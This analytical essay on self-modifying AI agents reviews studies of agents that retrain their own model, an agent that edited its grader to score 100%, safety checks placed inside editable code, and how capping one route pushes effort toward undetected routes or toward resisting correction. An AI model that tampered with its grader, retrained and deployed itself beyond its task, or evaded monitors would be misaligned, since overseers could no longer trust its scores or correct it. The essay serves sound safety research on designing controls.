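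Some agents have tools made for modifying themselves. Gödel Agent, an early self-improving system, has one called "action_adjust_logic", which changes small parts of the agent while it runs. SICA, the agent described in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), instead began with the basic tools of any coding agent, which let it edit files and run commands in a terminal. Its developers had it work on its own code in a loop, and the paper reports that its success rate on a random sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%.

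An engineer who wants to narrow Gödel Agent's declared channel can read its list of tools, find the ones that change the agent, and replace them with a form. SICA's list has no tools specifically for changing the agent, but it does have a file editor, which SICA needs to do its job. Permission to edit files also lets SICA change itself, but only because its own files are where the editor can reach them, and a list of tools doesn't show that.

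Several other ordinary tools can have the same effect:

| Tool | Why a company provides it | How it can change the agent |
|---|---|---|
| File editor | To fix bugs | Rewrites the prompt, control code or safety checks |
| Shell | To run tests and install software | Replaces a library that the harness loads |
| Training program | To improve a model's answers | Changes the weights the agent runs on |
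| Deployment tool | To release new versions | Decides which version of the agent starts next |
| Model setting | To switch to a cheaper or faster model | Swaps the whole model for another |

The model setting is easy to overlook. Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ouroboros* that an agent that can choose its own model provider can become more capable, refuse different requests or cost far more to run, while users see the same interface. A typed interface does not prevent these changes if the model setting is one of its fields, and a choice of eight models would add only three bits to the refund agent's record.

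### Irregular's experiment

In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular published an experiment in which an agent retrained its own model in the course of routine maintenance. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a system that used one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download) in two roles. One copy ran a coding agent. Another ran an application that the agent maintained, which translated plain requests into a query language called kelp. For example, a request for a new column containing the rating minus 1.09 should produce this:

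`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

Irregular had invented kelp for the experiment. At first, the application answered none of the test queries correctly. Irregular told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular didn't mention training, weights or deployment in its instruction.

The agent traced the problem to the shared model, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and deployed the result. The application and the agent loaded their weights from the same saved file, so the agent had also replaced the model that future instances of itself would run on.

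This was a reasonable engineering fix. A model can learn a new language from examples, and developers often fine-tune models for this purpose. The agent needn't have wanted to change itself, because it was fixing an application that happened to share its weights.

How often agents chose this repair depended strongly on their abilities and surroundings. They were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and the model's weights, and less likely when the application's own code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the update, which takes several steps after the decision to train. This unreliability is weak protection because developers are working hard to make agents better at long software tasks.

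Irregular had given the agent everything it needed, including the weights, the training tools and a way to deploy the new model. The experiment therefore shows what an agent may choose when all of this is within reach, not that it would search for its weights or break into a system to get them. A company that rents its model from another company's servers has no weights for its agents to change, but one that hosts an open model and has a coding agent that runs on it maintain its software has built much the same system as Irregular.

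Suppose the coding agent in such a shop retrains the shared model to answer questions about returns. The refund agent's five-field record doesn't change, but the new model may treat customers differently under the same settings. If the shop had tested all 62,914,560 records, those tests would have used the old model. Retraining is also a much wider channel than the record, since a model with seven billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits.

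Irregular demonstrated two kinds of side effect from retraining. The retrained model could take in private details and repeat them later, even when it could no longer read their source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. In both cases the change reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model. The demonstrations don't show how often an ordinary repair would cause such damage. Still, the first effect undoes much of what a narrow record achieves, because a retrained model could store a list of ten-digit phone numbers even though the refund record is too small to hold one.

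### An agent that edited its grader

Many self-modifying systems depend on a grader, a program or model that scores the agent, to determine which changes to keep. If the grader is a file the agent can edit, the agent can raise its score without improving.

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested this while building a system that evolves harnesses for writing secure code. A model proposes edits to the harness, and the grader runs the new version on programming tasks. One set of tasks comes from SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which the agent fills in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The solution must pass the project's tests and withstand a prepared attack. Before any evolution, solutions written with the original harness met both requirements on 46.7% of the 30 practice tasks.

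To protect its grader, the system normally runs each evaluation in an isolated container with no network connection. It also saves a copy of the scoring program, the task definitions and the tests before each edit, and restores them afterwards. When Yu and colleagues removed both protections, the agent immediately targeted the scoring program, `evaluate.py`, and the run reported 100% on every measure.

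A score is informative only if a worse agent would probably have received a lower one. Once the grader gives 100% to everything, an agent that writes secure code gets the same score as an agent that writes nothing, so the score isn't evidence that the code is good or bad. The selection loop also stops working, because every later version scores 100% too, including any that have lost a safety check.

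The two-gate rule for accepting edits fails here as well, because it assumes that somebody really measured the error.

Yu and colleagues removed the container and the file restoration together, so the test can't show whether either would have been enough alone. They also don't say how many times they ran it. But one run is enough to show that the danger is real. They point out that the code of meta-harness, an earlier system they compared with theirs, has no hard rule protecting the scoring files.

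Another of their runs scored 100% on every measure with all the protections switched on. In that run, the model that proposed edits could read the grader's raw error messages, and the loop accepted any new harness that didn't lower the share of working programs. Every program worked and every prepared attack failed, but Yu and colleagues inspected the code and found that it wasn't secure, even though the agent had passed a genuine test of security.

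They saw a milder version of this when they ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same tasks. It produced harnesses tailored to the kinds of fault in the practice set. One treated every fault as a read past the end of a block of memory during text decoding, and handled every repair accordingly. The share of practice tasks on which the code withstood the attack rose from 56.7% to 76.7%, but on unfamiliar kinds of crash it stayed at 46.7%. With Harmony Harness, the share rose to 93.3% on the practice tasks and 66.7% on the unfamiliar crashes.

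Restoring the grader's files can't prevent this, because the agent never changed them. The shop would need to judge the agent on test tickets that the selection loop never uses.

### A safety rule inside editable code

A safety check can be as exposed to the agent as a grader. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that any guardrail, permission check or isolation boundary built as a component of the agent becomes a target for the agent's own optimisation. They call this optimizer–optimizee collapse, because the same system is both making the improvements and being improved.

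In the state update, the machinery $F$ includes the program that checks the refund record, and so far it has stayed fixed. If the agent can edit $F$, then

$$s_{t+1} = F_t(s_t, d_t, w_t), \qquad \text{with } F_t \text{ contained in } s_t$$

and one edit can change the rules for all later edits. For example, if the refund agent had a file editor and could open the checking program, it could make the tone field accept any text. The limit of 25.9 bits would disappear without a single invalid record.

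Now suppose a selection loop rewrites the code and keeps the versions with the best customer ratings. The second check on refunds is a few lines of that code, which a model may delete as unnecessary or drop while tidying up. If the check lowers ratings, the loop keeps the version without it, just as with the record. Even if the check has no effect on ratings, nothing in the loop keeps it in place.

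Yu and colleagues faced this problem in their own system, where the code that the proposing model may edit includes the harness's own tests, which every new version must pass. The easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it, so a separate check confirms that every named test condition in the old version still exists in the new one. This prevents deletion, but a new version might still keep a condition and change the code that supplies its input.

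Lin and colleagues support their wider case with 40 attack scenarios on Hermes, an open-source agent that improves itself. All 40 harmful payloads persisted through its self-improvement process, and the security scanner blocked one attack. These figures don't quite fit together, since a blocked attack shouldn't persist, but the scanner stopped at most one attack either way. This is evidence that a scanner can miss the route by which an agent changes itself, but not that evolution weakened the scanner, so the argument about collapse still rests mainly on reasoning.

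They also overstate the problem by describing self-evolving agents as having no fixed part, with even the defence logic open to change. That is true of an agent whose checks are all in its own code. In Harmony Harness, the agent may rewrite the entire harness, but the scoring files stay the same.

Selection can also strengthen a defence written in editable code. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite the whole harness that protects an agent from prompt injection. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks sometimes require the agent to follow instructions from outside sources, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 50.4% to 3.0%. The agent completed 28 of 60 ordinary tasks, up from 27. On another benchmark, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, but so did the agent's helpfulness, from 54.8% to 48.3%.

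The defences improved because successful attacks counted against a harness and the harness couldn't alter the count. A rule in editable code is therefore about as secure as the score used to judge it. If the shop scores its agent on both customer ratings and undeserved refunds, selection may well improve the second check, but it won't support a rule against leaking addresses unless leaks are scored too.

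### Controls outside the agent's reach

A more reliable approach is to put the parts that control the agent where it can't write to them. Ouroboros, a coding agent that rewrites its own tools, prompts and core code, does this with a separate launcher that starts the agent, supervises its processes and can stop them. When the operator sends "/panic", the supervisor handles it before the agent sees it and shuts down all the agent's processes. The spending limit is also kept outside the agent, where its ordinary tools can't raise it.

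Razzhigaev and colleagues followed one public deployment, called Hope, for 161 days up to August 2026. Hope talked with about 3,600 people and spent $110,600 on models. Its code went through 1,085 changes, 94.2% of them written by the agent. The agent did not resist a shutdown in any recorded episode. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because it comes from a single deployment and the agent may never have had a reason to resist.

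The code that reviews Ouroboros's changes is in the same repository that the agent edits, so less of the system is fixed than you would expect from the launcher. The owner can choose among three modes. "Light" blocks all edits to the repository, "advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and "pro" also allows edits to protected files if they pass review. An approved change in "pro" could therefore weaken later reviews.

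A panel of models reviews each proposed change. The system fingerprints the change before the review and checks the fingerprint afterwards, so the agent can't get one change approved and install another. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of attempts, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful changes got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots.

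They also found that in some early benchmark runs, the agent inherited the operator's home directory and could leave files on the operator's real desktop. They gave later runs separate folders, which prevented this, but they say complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox than rules about where files belong.

*Evolution Under Fire* has a stricter boundary. Each new harness is a package of at most 128 files and 4 MiB. This sounds like a narrow channel, but

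$$4 \times 2^{20} \times 8 = 33{,}554{,}432$$

so a package can hold about 33.5 million bits, compared with 26 for the refund record. That is enough space for more text than *War and Peace*, and the package can contain programs as well as settings. As a limit on what the harness can express, it hardly matters.

The protection comes from limiting what the package can reach, which is close to the capability approach. A controller outside the package seals it before each run, so the harness can't edit itself while it works. The harness runs in a separate process that has no network connection or passwords and can't start other programs. It can read only its own files and Python's standard library. It must request each use of the model from the controller, up to 16 times per task. To use a tool, it returns a request that the benchmark's own program carries out. The controller also does the scoring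 and keeps the records.

Such a boundary would keep a rewritten refund agent away from its grader, but it wouldn't protect the shop's money. Paying refunds is the agent's job, so the harness could still request a payment, and the outside program would make it. The shop would have to put the second check in that outside program.

The three designs differ in what they leave open to change:

| System | What the agent or search may rewrite | What stays outside | Evidence about the boundary |
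|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Harness | The whole harness | Scoring program, tests and task definitions | The agent edited the grader once the protections were gone |
| Ouroboros | Tools, prompts and core code, plus protected files if the owner allows it | Launcher, emergency stop and spending limit | No recorded resistance to shutdown in 161 days |
| Evolution Under Fire | A package of up to 4 MiB | Controller, model access, tools and scoring | Better defences under a fixed grader, but no measure of attempts to break out |

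Only Yu and colleagues compared a system with and without its boundary. Their test is good evidence that protecting the scoring files stops the simplest kind of cheating. Wang and colleagues measured how well their harnesses resisted injected text, not whether a harness could escape from its process. None of these results shows how well the boundaries would hold against a capable agent trying to get past them.

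They also leave Irregular's route largely untested. Harmony Harness and *Evolution Under Fire* keep the task model fixed while the harness changes. Ouroboros changes its code and can change which model it calls, but its reported changes don't include retraining a model. A company whose agent has good reason to train a model needs another control.

### Approving training and deployment separately

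Irregular argues that training a model and deploying it can each be legitimate engineering but together produce a lasting change that nobody separately authorised. It recommends controls on whether a task allows changes to the model, and on how people evaluate and approve the result.

In the shop with the shared model, the coding agent would first have to propose training and give its reasons. Staff could ask whether a change to the application, such as adding the returns policy to its prompt, would be enough. If they agreed to training, the agent could prepare examples and run the training, but the new weights would go into a store that no running service loads from.

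A grader the agent can't edit would then compare the new model with the original, so small changes couldn't add up unnoticed. The grader would need tests for every service that shares the model, because an improvement on returns questions is little evidence of how the refund agent will treat a dishonest ticket, or how the coding agent will behave when it's next asked to fix something.

Finally, a person or program with no part in the training would release the exact file that passed, using a fingerprint like the one in Ouroboros to confirm the match. If these steps were separate, the agent could train any number of bad models without changing the one in use. A mistake in training would matter only if the grader missed it and the model was then released.

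The grader would still catch only what its tests cover. Testing a model with harmful requests could show that it had stopped refusing some of them. Memorised information is harder to detect, because the testers have to know what to ask for. The shop could keep the training examples and check whether the new model repeats any private details from them, or remove such details before training. The person who approves the release should see the training examples as well as the score.

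The shop could avoid part of the problem by giving the coding agent its own copy of the weights, so that retraining the application's model would leave the agent unchanged. At 16 bits per weight, a second model with seven billion weights needs a modest 14 gigabytes of extra memory. The application could still change in ways nobody intended, so its new model would need the same tests.

Separate approval also covers only the official way of deploying a model. An agent with a shell and a spare machine might run the new model there and send its own work to it. An agent that can change its model setting might not need to train anything, because it could switch to another company's model. The shop would therefore have to control that setting and the machines that can run a model, as well as the official release step.

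## When optimisation moves to another route

If staff stop the shop's coding agent from releasing new models, it may go back to editing the application, or it may run its new model on a spare machine. The second case is displacement, where closing one route leads to more use of another.

### Conditions for displacement

Optimisation can move to another route only if the agent's actions can reach it. The search for improvements must also be able to find that route, whether by planning or by trial and error. Using it must raise the score, or serve whatever else determines the agent's choices, by enough to outweigh any drawbacks.

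Suppose the shop takes the second-check switch off the refund agent's form and has the payment program check every refund above $60. The agent can still write "Pay large refunds in two parts" in its notes file. Customers give higher ratings when their money arrives sooner, and the agent could discover the trick by accident the first time it refunds a two-item order one item at a time. The extra payment costs almost nothing. All four conditions hold, so the agent may well start splitting refunds. If the payment program adds up all the payments on an order before applying the limit, splitting a refund no longer avoids the check, so the agent has little reason to do it, even though it can still write the note.

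### A model of divided effort

A small invented model shows how far a cap can shift an agent's behaviour. Ten units of effort are available, which could be trial versions in a selection loop or working steps for a planning agent. Permitted edits get $a$ units, another route gets $b$, and the total gain is

$$6\sqrt{a} + 2\sqrt{b}, \qquad a + b \le 10$$

The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first unit of effort on a route gains more than the tenth. The best split is the one where a little more effort would gain equally much on either route, which means $3/\sqrt{a} = 1/\sqrt{b}$, or $a = 9b$. That puts nine units into permitted edits and one into the other route. Limits change the result as follows:

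| Limits | Permitted edits ($a$) | Other route ($b$) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Cap of 1 on permitted edits | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| The same cap, and a charge of 2 per unit on the other route | 1 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| The charge without the cap | 9.89 | 0.11 | 19.3 |

The cap lowers the total gain from 20 to 12 but raises use of the other route ninefold. If harm is proportional to effort, the cap increases total harm whenever a unit of effort on the other route does more harm than a unit spent on permitted edits. That is quite likely if the permitted edits are readable and the other route isn't.

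With the charge, the agent uses the other route only up to $b = 0.25$, because further effort there would gain less than the charge on it. It leaves 8.75 units of effort unused. Even so, the cap more than doubles use of the other route compared with the charge alone.

A charge could be a penalty for getting caught. If a monitor notices one use in ten and the penalty for each detected use is 20, the average charge is 2. But if the agent learns to halve its chance of detection, the average charge falls to 1 and use of the route rises fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues more generally that when breaking a safety rule earns more reward after penalties than keeping it, reward optimisation can favour treating the rule as an obstacle. In a loosely analogous case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security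 Report* (2026), a training penalty on a model's written reasoning made the model discuss shortcuts less often, while the shortcuts it didn't mention became more common.

In the model, a cap can also lead the agent to start using a route it had ignored. Without the cap, the other route adds only about 1.03 to the total, because putting all ten units into permitted edits would already gain 18.97. With the cap, it adds 6. If finding the route takes a one-off 3 off the total, the agent benefits from looking for it only when the cap is in place. Designers who see no sign of the other route when they test an agent with a wide form can't assume that the agent will still ignore it once they narrow the form.

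Most of this depends on effort being able to move from one route to the other. If nine units of effort can go only into permitted edits and one only into the other route, the cap leaves $b$ at 1 and the total falls to 8. A team may be close to this case if it tunes settings with one program and writes memories with another, each on a fixed budget.

The model also leaves out harmless uses for spare effort. Suppose ordinary work, such as checking orders more carefully, gains $6\sqrt{c}$ for $c$ units of effort. Effort on the other route then rises from 0.53 units before the cap to 0.90 after it, an increase of 71% instead of ninefold. An agent with useful, permitted work to do is therefore less likely to turn to other routes.

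Finally, adding the two gains together assumes that neither route affects the other, but one may depend on the other. If the refund agent reads its notes only when a switch on the form is on, staff who lock that switch off both narrow the form and stop the agent from reading its notes.

### How an agent values its own future

Designers could also try to remove an agent's wish to change itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider this the more robust solution, because it would be hard to stop a highly intelligent agent from finding ways to self-modify (*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, 2016).

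In their model, the agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it chooses the policy or the utility function that it will have at the next step. (A utility function gives every history a score between 0 and 1, and so represents the agent's goals.) Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. An agent that plans ahead picks the action with the highest expected value:

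$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $u$ is a utility function, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The formula leaves two matters open. The agent might judge step $k$ by its present goals or by the goals it will have at that time. It might also expect its present policy to choose its later actions, or the policy it is about to install.

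Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and has the goal of earning reward. It finds a bug that lets it type a command instead, and the command sets its own utility to 1 whatever happens. To put invented numbers on the example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the agent earns 0.6 per move while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops caring. The three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would then compare the options like this:

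| Agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of playing on | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present ones | The new one | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because no future could score higher than 10. Everitt and colleagues warn that in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its meaningless score. The ignorant agent doesn't account for how the command will change its play, so it is indifferent to typing it and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent still cares about winning and foresees that it would play badly after typing the command, so it leaves its goals alone.

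For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy it installs will also act optimally by the original goals. Suppose that at some step the current policy is optimal but installs a successor that would choose badly after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some chance of happening, this successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, so an optimal policy would not have installed it. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy avoids modifying itself, whereas this result covers all optimal policies.

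How an agent values its future affects whether closing a route helps. A hedonistic agent gains as much from changing its goals through a file editor as through a form, so it still has a reason to try another route when one is closed. A realistic agent has no incentive to change its goals by any route, so designers don't have to find every one.

Under the theorem, an agent keeps its original goals whether or not they are good. If the refund agent's goal is high ratings, it will keep that goal and split refunds to serve it. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with what it observes. The chess agent could leave its utility function alone and alter the chess program to report a win. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. The coding agents in Irregular's study may not have considered this when they set out to repair an application.

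Realistic agents also resist correction. If the designers made a mistake in the original goals, the agent has a reason to stop them from fixing it, just as it has a reason not to change the goals itself. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can similarly resist corrections that lower its score, even without hostile intent. They suggest reserving some capacity for corrections, such as part of an adapter that ordinary optimisation is not allowed to use.

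A language model has no explicit utility function to put into the formula, so it doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. The theorems are more useful for deciding what designers should want from a planning agent than for predicting what present agents will do.

### Hidden incentives

An agent can have a reason to use a route but not use it, and a change in how it learns can make it start. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using learners that affect their own future inputs. For example, a news site's recommendation program can predict clicks more accurately either by learning what its readers like or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. The refund agent's replies similarly influence which tickets it gets next.

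Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. These stages correspond closely to the conditions for displacement. A route can raise the score and still go unused, because the search can't find it or because something else raises the score more.

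They built two simple tests in which a learner could improve its future inputs by performing worse now. In one, it predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ later, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the other number. A learner that takes the next step into account therefore benefits from the false prediction when $\sigma^2$ is comfortably above 0.25.

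The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the present reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating would mean it had begun to give up present reward to improve its own future inputs, which they treat as failing the test.

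Ordinary gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does well by investing in the future, and frequent replacement creates more chances to copy it.

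Part of the explanation is that selection depends on results over a longer period than each learner's training does. But some learners failed even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier and is receiving the reward for that move, so selection favours it even though its current move lowers its reward. To test this, they ran Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move, with no selection among learners. It still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last move, its estimates came mostly from the top left and bottom right of the table, and comparing those two cells makes cooperating look better.

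The refund agent could fail the same way. If the shop runs 20 versions and copies the best-rated ones, it adds this kind of selection without changing the form or the ratings. A version that promises refunds in its tickets may get good ratings today because it made similar promises last week.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which gives each learner its own copy of the environment, then rotates the learners so that each inherits the effects of another's actions. A learner that makes a sacrifice for the future therefore benefits a competitor. Context swapping made the results of both tests almost the same as they were without selection, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

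It didn't work in Krueger and colleagues' third experiment, a simulated news site. They built the simulation so that showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, accuracy rose faster than without selection, but readers' interests also drifted further and the mix of readers changed sooner. Because the readers' responses were built in, the experiment shows that selection can increase such shifts, but not how large they are on real sites.

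For the shop, context swapping would mean rotating the versions among separate groups of customers, so that no version keeps receiving replies to its own promises. The groups would have to stay separate, because rotation has much less effect if all the versions search the same old tickets and so benefit from each other's promises. Given the result on the news site, the shop would also need to test whether rotation works for its own customers.

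### Removing the incentive

Context swapping hides an incentive from the learner without removing it, so another change to the training could reveal it again. Designers can instead change the objective so that the agent gains nothing from the behaviour. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops this approach for "delicate state". A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The approach removes the agent's incentive to control such things, whereas most methods try to write a better reward for them.

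The method divides the state of the world into a robust part $s$ and a delicate part $z$. The agent should not be able to raise its score through $z$, but it may still affect $z$ by accident. The method is therefore safe only if $z$ is also stable, meaning that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to do harm.

The shop could treat the agent's old replies as delicate by scoring each version on tickets whose earlier replies all came from one fixed version. No version could then raise its score through its own past promises, which would remove the incentive to build up a useful ticket history. But the agent's sentence about approving refunds under $60 was a side effect of saving time, not an attempt to influence later versions. Because such side effects can still change ticket histories, the histories aren't stable in the sense this method requires, and the shop would still have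 to stop the agent from mistaking its old replies for policy.

Krueger and colleagues point out that removing a learner's incentive to change people's preferences neither prohibits it from changing them nor gives it an incentive to keep them fixed. They often prefer to remove only the incentive, because preferences can change for good reasons, such as a sound argument. Similarly, the shop may want tomorrow's agent to learn from an honest record of what it told a customer.

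### Selection, attackers and planners

Nobody decides to move effort in a selection loop, but narrowing one route can still strengthen selection on another. Suppose versions of the refund agent get different ratings partly because of their records and partly because of promises each has left in its own customers' tickets. Let these two causes be independent, with variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and let $\sigma_n^2$ be the variance from luck, such as which customers happen to write in. If all three follow the usual bell curve and the loop keeps a fixed share of the best-rated versions, the average advantage that these versions have in their promises is proportional to

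$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

With variances of 9, 1 and 0, this is 0.32. If the shop gives every version the same record, $\sigma_a^2$ falls to zero and the figure rises to 1. The loop now selects about three times as strongly for promises, because nothing else distinguishes the versions. But if luck contributes a variance of 90, the same change raises the figure only from 0.100 to 0.105. Noise this large almost eliminates displacement, unless the shop averages its ratings over enough customers to reduce the noise.

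An outside attacker's goal is separate from the agent's score. An attacker who wants undeserved refunds may use a route that lowers ratings, so ensuring that a route no longer raises the score is no protection. Attackers can also switch routes easily. If the tone field rejects their text, they can put it in a ticket and hope that the agent copies it into its notes. One success may be enough if the agent stores the result. Lin and colleagues divide self-evolving agents into 25 combinations of component and stage of self-evolution, and judge that 17 face critical threats with no effective defence. That count is their own assessment of where attacks could enter and does not measure how often attackers switch routes.

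A planning agent can compare routes before it tries any of them. It might read in the payment program's manual that checks apply only above $60 and work out the split payment without ever having tried it. This makes discovery easier and displacement faster than in a selection loop. A planner can also take a warning into account. If it reads in the manual that staff review split payments, and why the limit exists, an agent that cares about the shop's intentions may drop the idea, while one that cares only about its ratings may look for a way around the review.

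### The case against expecting displacement

Defenders of narrow channels can reply that most possible routes are poor substitutes for a form. A message encoded in reply times is noisy, a promise in an old ticket has no effect until somebody opens it, and retraining a model takes equipment that most agents don't have. In the effort model, a route that requires a one-off effort above 6 stays unused even after the cap. Closing the easiest remaining routes could therefore be enough, even if the designers can't list every route.

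The learning experiments partly support this view. Ordinary learners usually ignored an incentive that Krueger and colleagues had built to be easy to find. On the simulated news site, selection increased the shift in readers only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Weaker recommenders caused less shift than those trained without selection. But because better learners found a route that weaker ones missed, a more capable successor may use a route that today's agent ignores.

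There is little direct evidence that narrowing a self-modification channel displaces optimisation to another route. Krueger and colleagues changed how learners were selected but left every route open. Yu and colleagues' agent edited its grader after they removed the grader's protections, which shows what can happen when a route opens. The closest case comes from Irregular, whose coding agents were less likely to propose retraining when there was a clear fix in the application's code, but that fix was an ordinary repair, not a channel for self-modification. The drift in stored ratings and the trails that helped the grid agents both appeared even though nobody had closed another route. The shop therefore has reason to watch its notes and tickets whether or not displacement occurs.

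The shop could test for displacement by running the same agent on simulated customers with a wide form and with a narrow one, and under each form either keeping its notes or wiping them every night. Suppose wiping the notes lowers undeserved refunds from 5% to 4% under the wide form, but from 5% to 2% under the narrow one. The notes would then account for one percentage point with the wide form and three with the narrow one. This would be evidence that narrowing the form had moved some of the agent's learning into its notes. If wiping them made the same difference under both forms, the notes would still be a problem, but the narrow form would not have made it worse.
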